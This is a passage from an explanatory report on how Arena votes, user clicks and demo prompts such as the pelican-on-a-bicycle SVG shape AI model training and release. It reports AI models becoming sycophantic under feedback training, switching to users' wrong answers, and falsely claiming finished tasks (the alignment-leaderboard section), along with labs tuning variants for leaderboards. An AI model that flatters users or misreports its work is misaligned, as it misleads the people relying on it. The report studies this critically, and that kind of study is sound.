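To estimate how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training examples from Arena (0%, 30% or 70%). Each version answered 500 difficult prompts from ArenaHard, a test that Arena's researchers had built from visitors' questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

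| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, which would be worth about 200 rating points if human voters agreed with the judge. Arena objected that they might not, since a language model, rather than human voters, judges ArenaHard's fixed set of questions. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings correlate with Arena's at 98.6%. But that correlation comes from models without this training, and the training may raise the judge's scores more than it raises human ratings. Arena is right that the experiment did not measure a gain on its own leaderboard.

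Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly, and Singh and colleagues conclude from this that the gains were specific to Arena-style questions. But a multiple-choice test can't measure whether a model has become better at explaining things, so some of the improvement may have been useful outside Arena.

The study also doesn't show that any large company trained on Arena data to raise its rating, although Singh and colleagues think this is likely. The clearest example of training in response to votes is still the RSI Arena agent that lengthened its model's answers.

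### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download on April 5, 2025. The announcement gave an Arena score of 1417, enough for second place, but credited it to an "experimental chat version" that differed from the downloadable model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes in its conference abstract an unnamed provider that tested 27 private variants before publishing a model that ranked second. This description matches Singh and colleagues' account of Meta.

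Users soon noticed that the two versions behaved differently. In an April 8 statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said it was releasing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles for public review. Many of that version's answers were long and chatty, with many emojis. LMArena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized for human preference. It promised to update its policies and add the downloadable version to the site.

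That version scored about 1,270 and ranked 32nd. With a gap of nearly 150 points, the experimental version would be expected to win about 70% of battles between the two. The best of 27 identical copies, with 1,000 votes each, would gain only about 22 points by luck, so most of the gap must reflect a real difference in how much voters liked the answers. More votes would have confirmed the experimental version's high rating without revealing that readers couldn't download that model.

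Ahmad Al-Dahle, who then led Meta's generative AI group, denied in April 2025 that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets, and attributed uneven performance to services that were still being set up. In January 2026, after leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Both accounts can be true, because a company can pick a flattering version for each test without training on the test questions. LeCun did not run the Llama 4 team, but he was a senior figure at Meta, which gives his remark some weight.

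In a later post about *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Willison called LMArena's statement a "pseudo-apology". He noted that Arena's community enjoys trying unreleased models, but he was surprised by how much private testing the paper found.

The Maverick case is strong evidence that Meta tuned a model for voters, but weaker evidence that votes shaped the product, because the version developers could download was not the one that had done so well with voters.

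Arena's policy of April 2026 closes much of this gap. A company that wants an early score for a model available only on Arena must confirm in writing that the public release will be identical. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model from the leaderboard until it can evaluate the model again. The company must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. If a model was tested anonymously before release, Arena labels its score preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In its reply to the paper, Arena had proposed this label only when a company tested more than ten models in parallel.

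These rules should remove most of the lucky gains and prevent another mismatch like Maverick's. They may also give votes more influence over what companies release, because a company can no longer earn a score with a crowd-pleasing version and then release a plainer one. This is an improvement if voters prefer better answers, but it could make the released model worse if they respond mainly to length or charm.

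The policy does not adopt two of the main recommendations in Singh and colleagues' paper, which were that Arena permanently publish every variant's score and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Companies may still test multiple variants, subject to Arena's capacity, and receive the results privately. Without the rejected variants' scores, outsiders can't tell whether a company passed over a more accurate model because voters found it less appealing.

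### A business that ranks its customers

In September 2025, Arena introduced AI Evaluations, a paid service that offered AI companies and other businesses detailed analysis of how Arena's visitors responded to their models, samples of the feedback, and guaranteed delivery dates. By the end of the year, annualized revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) was about $30 million. It passed $100 million in June 2026, as Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in the post *$100M in eight months*. The site then had more than 10 million monthly visitors and had collected over 82 million votes.

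This income is less predictable than a subscription. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that customers pay according to how much they use the service. According to the research firm Sacra, revenue rises with the number of evaluation campaigns, battles, votes and prompts that customers run, so Arena's growth depends on how actively AI labs test and release models.

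LMArena announced a $150 million funding round in January 2026 in *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*. The round, led by the venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment office, valued the company at $1.7 billion. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

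Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it also ranks. To limit this conflict of interest, it has promised that the leaderboard is free to read and that it evaluates every publicly released model by the same method, whatever its commercial interest. The notes to Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, an interview with Angelopoulos, describe the public leaderboard as "a charity, not a pay-to-play system" and state that companies can't pay to add or remove a model. Under Arena's policy, the site can't stop testing a public model once it has started, and it publishes the score when testing is complete.

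*The Leaderboard Illusion* presents no evidence that a company bought a better rating. The private tests it examined also predate AI Evaluations, so revenue from that service can't explain them. Arena has a strong reason to protect its ratings, because customers would have little use for results they didn't trust. Outsiders can only partly check the ratings with Arena's published code and data, because Arena releases just a portion of its votes. Singh and colleagues found that the released datasets left out private battles.

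The conflict is more likely to affect the rules for testing. Arena's evaluation business now gives it a financial reason to keep private testing, which lets companies select models by votes. If customers pay for evaluations of unreleased models, a strict limit on private variants could reduce Arena's income, and publishing every failed variant's score might discourage companies from testing there. Money is not the only possible reason for keeping the practice, since Arena allowed private testing before it sold evaluations and has defended it as useful to both developers and visitors.

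Paid evaluation could also reduce the influence of simple preference if customers ask for other measurements. Arena released an alignment leaderboard with its October funding, as described in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The leaderboard checks whether models take actions the user didn't request, misattribute statements or facts, or falsely claim to have finished a task. In the preliminary results, several OpenAI models ranked near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth. A model that claims to have finished an online shop without building the part that saves orders might win a quick vote, but it should lose credit here for the false claim.

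## How user clicks enter training

Arena's voters visit a website to compare models, but AI companies also collect reactions from people using their products, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, occasional choices between two answers, and records of who comes back the next day. These signals measure approval, preference or engagement, and a company can turn them into a reward during training or use them to choose between finished versions of a model. The evidence doesn't show any company rewarding a model for answers that people share, so any gain in shareability is at most a by-product.

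### From a click to a changed model

To train on clicks, a company first saves requests and answers together with users' reactions. It then trains a reward model to predict those reactions. If users either click thumbs-up or don't, the reward model gives each answer a score r that fits

P(thumbs-up) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r))

If users choose between answers A and B, only the gap between the two scores matters:

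P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, with a score for each answer instead of each model. The scores then guide the chat model's reinforcement learning.

Suppose people ask a chatbot to check their business plans. Some answers open with praise, and some contain an error in the profit forecast that most readers miss. When two answers are equally accurate, users choose the one with praise 60% of the time. When two answers have the same tone, they choose the accurate one 55% of the time. The reward model can fit these choices by adding 0.41 for praise (the natural logarithm of 60/40) and subtracting 0.20 for the error (the natural logarithm of 55/45). An answer that praises the plan and gets the forecast wrong then scores about 0.2 higher than a plain, correct one, even though users preferred accuracy when it was the only difference.

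Training can turn this slight advantage into a strong tendency. Suppose the model writes the two versions equally often, and each update trains it to imitate the highest-scoring of four answers. The plain version is chosen only when all four are plain, which happens one time in 16. So a version that users would choose 55% of the time makes up 94% of the new training data. Developers usually limit this drift by penalizing large departures from the starting model and by adding other rewards.

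*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves which kind of bias in people's comparisons leads a reward model to favor agreement over correctness. In its experiments, this preference predicted which way the chat model's behavior would change. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models in public use on questions they had first judged correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to it between 12% and 87% of the time, depending on the reward model and the test. An attempt to suppress this tendency inside the models lowered the rate in 17 of 20 cases but raised it from 76% to 89% in another.

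A model can also carry a rewarded style into settings where it was not rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had trained a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and the reward for it tended to favor answers containing those words. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, the words also became more common in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as in answers written with them. OpenAI thinks that some of the model's answers containing these words then became examples for later training. That reward did not involve user clicks, but if users reward praise in casual chat, the model could presumably start praising their business plans in the same way.

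### A heart on one message in a thousand

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta researchers Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the whole process on the live Meta AI chatbot, using the heart emoji that people could add to an answer. They chose hearts partly because hearts were correlated with users coming back. When the share of answers that a new user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are only correlations, and people who enjoy a chatbot are likely both to click hearts and to come back.

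Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. The researchers built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had one, and trained a reward model to predict hearts. They then trained three versions of a large Llama 3 chat model, with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The versions differed only in the weight given to the heart reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

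| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The answers became more cheerful and gained exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

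In the training data, people often used a heart to close a friendly conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chat model learned from this to say goodbye more often, even to people who had not finished talking. When one user typed gibberish several times, the aggressive version answered each message with another farewell. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

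Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means only 28 more per 100,000 answers, but the change in tone probably affected far more conversations. Han and colleagues describe helpfulness and safety as largely maintained, which is fair for the moderate version. The aggressive version, which produced the 28% gain, lost 16% of its helpfulness score. Han and colleagues attribute the loss to a fixed optimization budget, an explanation similar to Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of divided effort. The heart reward also penalized some appropriate refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them. The researchers relied on the separate safety reward to offset this.

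The reward model could also predict how users would react to versions that had never trained on hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live trials. Han and colleagues recommend using such scores, alongside other checks, to decide which versions to release. A company that followed this advice would select for hearts even if it didn't train on them.

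### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used clicks in both ways when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each combining many small changes that staff had tested separately. The April update combined memory changes, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

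*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engagement mattered when OpenAI chose which version of ChatGPT to release. The New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and gave these to some users in an A/B test, where different users get different versions. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

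The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, however, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user with over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone had identified the problem before the launch, but in both, the company went ahead because the measured results looked good and the objections rested on judgment. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to weigh against the user trial, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

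The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and was complete the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

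That previous version, from March, also had the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which included the March one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI introduced the additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks only in April, which weakens the case that the clicks were the sole cause. They probably made an existing tendency worse.

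OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user trials looked good, and offer some versions to volunteers first. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. This last promise is harder to keep than it sounds, because an obvious measure of long-term satisfaction is how often people return, and HH had done well on that measure.

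A spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI tracks whether users return because this shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. But in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, increased use is weak evidence that users are better off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though we can't tell from these cases how much any one update contributed.

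### How much flattery comes from preferences

Two studies from the fall of 2026 complicate the natural explanation that people like flattery and models learn it from them.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used a language model to grade how much answers agreed with the user in three collections of human choices. In Arena's votes, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other 28% of the time, less agreeable 20% of the time, and equally agreeable 52% of the time. Much of this preference for agreement was reasonable. For example, the more agreeable answer led by 14 percentage points when the user had made a valid factual claim.

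The results were more worrying for mistaken claims about morals and relationships, where the more agreeable answer led by 23 points at Arena. It led by only 3 points in a dataset where paid workers chose the more helpful answer, and trailed by 2 in one researchers designed to capture diverse values across five countries. How much a model learns to flatter may therefore depend on whom a company asks and how it asks them. ChatGPT users who rate advice about their own lives may be more like Arena's voters than like paid workers, though the study did not examine product clicks.

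Flattery can also arise without human feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge in place of people. When the judge's instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness, the model wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions suppressed those values. The team had searched for values likely to have this effect, so typical instructions might have a smaller effect. Across 14 finished models, adding a user profile before the question made wrongful agreement 7 percentage points more common. That fits OpenAI's suspicion that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse.

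*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models for sycophancy at each stage of their training, using three tests. After training to imitate example answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after the next stage, preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

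This is good evidence that preferences are not the main source of flattery in those models. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because Yang and colleagues did not test a reward based on product clicks. Preferences may also have entered training before the preference stage. OpenAI, for instance, takes some of its example answers from existing models, which may have learned to please users in their own preference training. But the study is evidence against any plan to remove flattery by fixing only the last stage.

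### Users who wanted the warmth back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. Platformer reported a large backlash to the decision to cut off access to the older model. Some users called the new model colder and felt they had lost a friend.

In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. A business goal is not a training reward, but it gives staff a reason to prefer whichever candidate model brings people back.

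Altman declared a "code red" in early December, in a memo that the Wall Street Journal obtained. According to AP's summary of the Journal's report, he asked for more work on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization while other products waited. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* also quotes the memo, in which Altman wanted "better use of user signals" and wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena."

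The memo matters because in it OpenAI's chief executive asks for both better use of customers' reactions and a high rank in a public vote. It concerns preference and possibly engagement, but the quoted phrases don't mention sharing or explain what better use would involve. Tangermann interprets better use as a push for engagement even if it increases sycophancy. It could equally include giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI had promised after the April update.

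OpenAI had led the leaderboard before with a model whose score depended partly on style. According to Coagulopath's blog post *The Fate of GPT-4o*, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o dropped by 50 points under style control but stayed in first place. Coagulopath attributes the model's rating to aggressive tuning for human preference. This is an inference from the ratings, because the drop shows that voters liked the model's style but doesn't show why the model had that style.

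Users kept protesting until OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. One wrote on X that other models merely say "I love you", while "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". SlashGear's *4 Big Changes Coming To ChatGPT In 2026* cites the company's figure that just 0.1% of users still chose the model by then. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.1% of them would be 800,000 people.

Fortune (2026) reported that after users complained, OpenAI took into account their wish for GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. This may be the clearest case of public reaction shaping the product, and it did not depend on a reward model. After GPT-5.1 came out, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the investigation that followed first identified the model's references to goblins.

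Letting each person choose a tone reduces the conflict between those who want warmth and those who find it grating. Sycophancy is still a risk, since the people who most need correction may choose the friendliest setting.

### Preference as a selling point

Some companies advertise that users prefer a new model. The first result in xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), which announced a model released that November, is that users preferred it to the old model in 64.78% of blind comparisons. That is equivalent to a lead of about 106 points on Arena's scale. xAI had run the comparisons over two weeks while quietly giving early versions to a growing share of its users. The announcement also reports first place on Arena, where the earlier Grok 4 had ranked 33rd.

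This success was measured by users' choices, but those choices apparently did not supply the training reward. xAI used other AI models as judges to tune the model's style and personality. One sample request in the announcement asks for "a hit X post" in which Grok discovers that it is conscious. xAI presumably chose this example to show that its model can write posts people will share, but that doesn't mean it trained the model on how often people shared its posts.

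Grok 4.1 was more sycophantic than Grok 4, according to the model card, a technical document released with it. Its sycophancy score was 0.23, or 0.19 in its reasoning mode, compared with 0.07 for Grok 4, The Decoder reported. The rate of deception on a test of honesty rose from 0.43 to 0.46, or 0.49 with reasoning. However, xAI reported significantly fewer factual errors when people asked for information. The two models differed in many ways, so these scores can't show that tuning Grok 4.1's personality caused the extra sycophancy.

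By April 2026, xAI (2026) had named sycophancy as a harmful tendency in its model card for Grok 4.20. The company wrote that it penalizes such tendencies during training and uses a language model to judge their severity. If the penalty is large enough, a model can keep the style that users like without the false agreement. But this requires a judge that can recognize flattery, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment suggests that judges with the wrong instructions reward flattery.

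OpenAI put more weight on accuracy in its 2026 announcements. In May it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model and promised more accurate and more personal answers with fewer gratuitous emojis. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that such changes could make people rely on the chatbot more. TechRadar reported that OpenAI also moved to reduce "teaser-style" phrasing that year. If that means closing lines that hint at more to come, such lines could increase replies without making the answers more useful.

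In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) promoted a model that would correct users when agreement wasn't useful. In the company's tests on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. The announcement gives no figure for how often users preferred the new model. It also advertises shorter answers with less formatting, although longer, more heavily formatted answers have tended to win votes at Arena.

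## Popular demo prompts as informal tests

Anyone with access to a new model can give it a prompt already used on other models and post the result. A few such prompts have become informal public tests. The best known comes from the software developer Simon Willison, who asks each new model to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle".

An SVG is a picture written as code. In an answer from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 that Willison saved (simonw, 2026), the code first covers a 500-by-500 canvas with a pale blue rectangle, then adds a ground shadow, an ellipse 360 units wide centered at (250, 410). The model has to choose numbers like these for every wheel, wing and pedal, usually without seeing the picture they produce.

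Viewers need no expertise to judge a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, because they can see whether the wheels are round and the feet reach the pedals. The picture fits in a post, and because the prompt never changes, people can compare it with years of earlier attempts. In *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison counted 30 significant model releases in six months and found benchmark scores and leaderboards increasingly unsatisfying. The drawings were a quick alternative to these, and they also spread well. In *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, Willison (2026) lists having something to share among the reasons for continuing, and mentions that readers of the forum Hacker News ask where the pelican is when it arrives late.

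Another popular prompt asks for a program that shows ten balls bouncing inside a spinning hexagon. The balls have to fall, slow down and rebound from moving walls, and a viewer quickly notices if one escapes. The testing company Artificial Analysis displays different models' versions side by side in *Balls bouncing inside a spinning hexagon*. Researchers present their own coding model's attempt on the web page *AZR Proposed Programs*, under the heading "Spinning Hexagon Vibe Check".

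Willison's test began in late 2024 as a joke about how hard models are to compare. For about a year, better models tended to draw better pelicans, but by July 2026 Willison thought this connection was "mostly severed". The open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, drew better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, although Willison did not consider it as capable as Fable.

Goodhart's law would predict such a break if companies had started training for pelicans. A more innocent explanation is that much recent progress has been in long tasks that require tools, which a single drawing doesn't test. The prompt still shows some differences between related models. In Willison's *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (2026), every GPT-6 Astra drawing looked better than the best one from GPT-5.6 Sol.

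### Signs that companies pay attention

Google briefly showed a pelican on a bicycle in its main developer presentation in May 2025, as Willison (2025) noticed. An animator had made it with code that Google's Gemini model helped write. In February 2026, Google's announcement of *Gemini 3.1 Pro* promoted the model's ability to generate animated SVGs for websites from text prompts. Jeff Dean, who leads work on Gemini, posted a video of a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car, an ostrich on roller skates, a turtle on a skateboard and a dachshund driving a limousine.

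The choice of animals looks like a reply to Willison. Three months earlier, in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) had promised to use "all manner of creatures riding all sorts of transportation devices" to test any model that drew an excellent pelican. In the post *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), Willison quotes that promise beside the video and praises Google for showing something its older models couldn't do.

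Willison collected later examples in *163 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*. OpenAI's September 2026 video introducing GPT-6 Astra to developers includes a pelican on a bicycle. In November, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shared a game in which the player cycles around the company's campus as a pelican. These examples suggest that companies expect pelicans to attract attention, but they don't show how often people shared them or whether anyone trained a model for the test.

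OpenAI has denied doing so. Willison's 2025 post quotes an employee, Aidan McLaughlin, as saying "we do not hill climb on svg art". Hill climbing means repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its score on a task. The denial covers SVG art in general, not just pelicans, but it came well before GPT-6 Astra. In October 2026 Willison called Google the only lab whose staff he knew had invested in SVG specifically. That is good evidence that Google aimed training or development effort at SVG, but it could have done so for web designers rather than because of the pelican test.

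Willison gave two reasons to doubt that companies were training for the pelican. The first, that even the best drawings were still "laughably awful", is no longer persuasive because the drawings have improved so much. The second was that a company would get caught when its model drew a fine pelican but failed with other animals. This argument still holds, but only if someone tests other animals. In April 2026 Willison asked two models for an opossum on an electric scooter, and both drew a lively animal on a vehicle. However, one or two pictures can't show whether a company trained for the pelican, because the same model can draw well on one attempt and badly on the next.

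### Castillo's 1,008 drawings

In July, Castillo (2026) carried out a much more systematic check in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts, each worded nearly the same as Willison's. Seven models drew every combination three times, producing 1,008 images. Three models came from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max) and four from American ones (Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra).

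Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each image from 1 to 5 on the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action, and the image's score was the average of the three ratings. These scores are an AI's ratings of drawing quality, so they don't measure people's preferences, engagement or sharing.

Pelicans came sixth among the eight animals, and bicycles came fifth among the six vehicles. Pelicans on bicycles ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. If companies had worked hard on this drawing, one would expect it to rank higher, but the low rank could also mean that the drawing is difficult. A bicycle needs matching wheels, a frame that reaches both axles, handlebars, a seat and pedals, and the judge found one of these missing or disconnected in two thirds of the bicycle images. Planes came last partly because some models took "plane" to mean a flat surface and drew the animal standing on it,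 so the bicycles' rank may be too high.

To allow for difficulty, Castillo fitted a regression that divides each score into parts:

score = lab's general level + difficulty of the combination + lab's boosts for pelicans, for bicycles and for the exact pair + chance

If pelicans on bicycles score 3.0 on average across the labs, and one lab's other drawings score half a point above average, its pelican on a bicycle should score about 3.5. If it scores 4.2 instead, the extra 0.7 points may be a sign of special training. The full regression also checks whether the lab is unusually good at drawing pelicans or bicycles in general.

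No lab had a statistically significant boost for pelicans in general, with estimates ranging from −0.11 to +0.14 points. For bicycles, estimates ranged from −0.18 for Grok 4.5 to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and only the Gemini result passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.022). However, Castillo ran 21 such tests, and about one in 20 would pass that threshold by chance. Correcting for the number of tests lowers the threshold to about 0.002, which the Gemini result does not meet.

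No lab had a statistically significant boost for the exact combination of a pelican riding a bicycle. The largest was +0.35, for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (p = 0.12). If Z.ai had been training its models on this prompt, its later models would probably have kept improving at it, but in November 2026 Willison found GLM-5.4's pelican "not great" and the bicycle's frame oddly built.

Castillo also looked for signs that models had memorized a particular scene. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, the only combination to do so. But 81% of all bicycle images and 78% of all pelican images also faced right, and in three other combinations all but one or two images faced the same way. Details were repeated no more often in the images of pelicans on bicycles than in those of other combinations. Every flamingo on a boat came with a sun, for example, and 38% of otters on planes wore scarves.

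### What the experiment could have missed

The 95% intervals average about ±0.6 points. That figure probably describes the estimates for the exact combination, since the Gemini bicycle result implies a much narrower interval of about ±0.23. With intervals of ±0.6, the experiment could miss a sizable effect. The score averages three ratings, so a company could raise two of them by 0.9 points each and add only 0.6 to the score. The experiment would detect a true 0.6-point boost to the score only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the boost to the score would have to be nearly 0.9 points.

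Drawing 12 images per combination instead of three would halve the width of the intervals and raise the cost of the experiment from about $80 to roughly $320. More images would not make up for a poor judge, though. Castillo used only one judge and did not check whether it gave the same image the same score twice. The judge also comes from the same family as GPT-5.6 Terra, but this is a limited problem because a bias toward one lab's style would raise that lab's scores for all 48 combinations.

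The regression could also miss a boost shared by every lab, because it compares each lab with the average lab. If all seven had trained on the pelican and gained a point each, the combination would appear one point easier and no lab would show a boost. The low ranking makes this less likely, since the drawing would have to be so hard that it ranked 42nd even with the extra point. The experiment also covers just one model from each lab. It does not include Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had promoted for its SVG animation, or GPT-6 Astra, which came out later.

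Willison (2026) called the experiment "excellent" and far more diligent than his own spot checks. It is the best evidence so far on whether companies train for this one prompt, and it makes it unlikely that any of the seven labs has a large, unusual boost. As Castillo points out, the experiment can't detect training on SVG drawing in general, because that would improve every combination at once.

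### One prompt, a category or a general skill

A company could train a model on the pelican prompt alone, on a category such as animals riding vehicles, or on SVG drawing as a whole. It could also do none of these and still get better pelicans from a model that reasons better about space. Each of these should produce a different pattern of improvement over the company's previous model:

| Source of the improvement | Pelican on a bicycle | Otter on a scooter | Octopus playing a pipe organ | Same scenes in a 3D program |
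|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the one prompt | Large | Small | Small | Small |
| Training on animals riding vehicles | Large | Large | Small | Small |
| Training on SVG drawing | Large | Large | Large | Small |
| Better spatial reasoning | Large | Large | Large | Large |

The real patterns would be less clear-cut, since practice with one kind of drawing usually helps somewhat with others. Castillo's grid covers only the first two columns, so it can separate the top row from the other three but can't distinguish those three from each other. This limitation matters most for Google. Willison wrote in July that Gemini may have been optimized "for any combination of an animal on a vehicle". The scenes in Dean's video are consistent with that suspicion, but they are equally consistent with general SVG training, and Google chose which results to show.

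The octopus comes from Gally's *Pelican-bicycle alternatives* (2026), a set of thirty prompts. A few others also show an animal operating a vehicle, such as a sloth steering an excavator. Some are less similar to the pelican on a bicycle, such as a hedgehog playing an accordion or an orchid supporting a pergola. If a new Gemini model improved much more on the excavator than on the accordion, that would suggest category training. A broader check could use *SVGenius* (2025), whose 2,377 queries cover understanding, editing and generating SVG code.

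A convincing test would compare each new model with its predecessor on all these kinds of task, with many drawings per prompt and several judges who don't know which model drew what. Some prompts would have to be new and unpublished. Gally's site has instructions for AI companies' crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore them. Models may also learn from published pelicans during pretraining without anyone intending it. Willison doubts that this helps them much, because a model that learned from his collection would draw very strange birds. One developer has published a mislabeled set to confuse future models, in which "Pelican Riding a Bicycle #1" is a bear on a snowboard.

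### When category training is useful

Training on the pelican alone would be a clear distortion, because hardly anyone needs that drawing and the result would mislead people who take it as a sign of wider ability. Training on SVG as a whole looks more like ordinary product improvement. Web designers use SVGs for icons, diagrams and animations, and Google notes in its announcement that they stay sharp at any size and take up little space compared with video. Public attention did some good if a popular test led a company to notice that its model drew badly and to fix the problem for everyone.

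Whether training on animals riding vehicles is worthwhile depends on how far the skill carries over to other tasks. A model that learns to attach legs to pedals may also get better at joining the parts of a machine in a technical diagram. If it learns only to draw cheerful animals on wheels, the company has put effort into a demonstration instead of something people need.

SVG drawings also have less room for hidden flaws than generated web applications, because the picture is most of the product. Some include more than a picture, though. Willison found that GLM-5.1 drew an excellent pelican in April 2026 but added an animation that sent the bird into a corner of the screen. The fault was visible, and the model corrected it when asked.

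Even when SVG training is useful, it leaves the public able to infer less about the rest of the model from its pelican drawing. Someone choosing a model for accounting software learns little from a good drawing if one company has trained its model to draw and another has not. This does little harm as long as people treat the test as a joke, and Willison himself tells readers not to compare models with it.

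Popular demo prompts may also push models slightly toward decoration. Recent Gemini pelicans often have hats, scarves and a fish in the basket, none of which are in the prompt. In Willison's *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican* (2026), Anthropic's model showed less flair than Gemini 3.7 Flash, but Willison did not count this against it because "I didn't *ask* for flair". The extras probably make a better social media post, but a designer who wanted a plain icon would have to delete them.

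## How viral launches move company priorities

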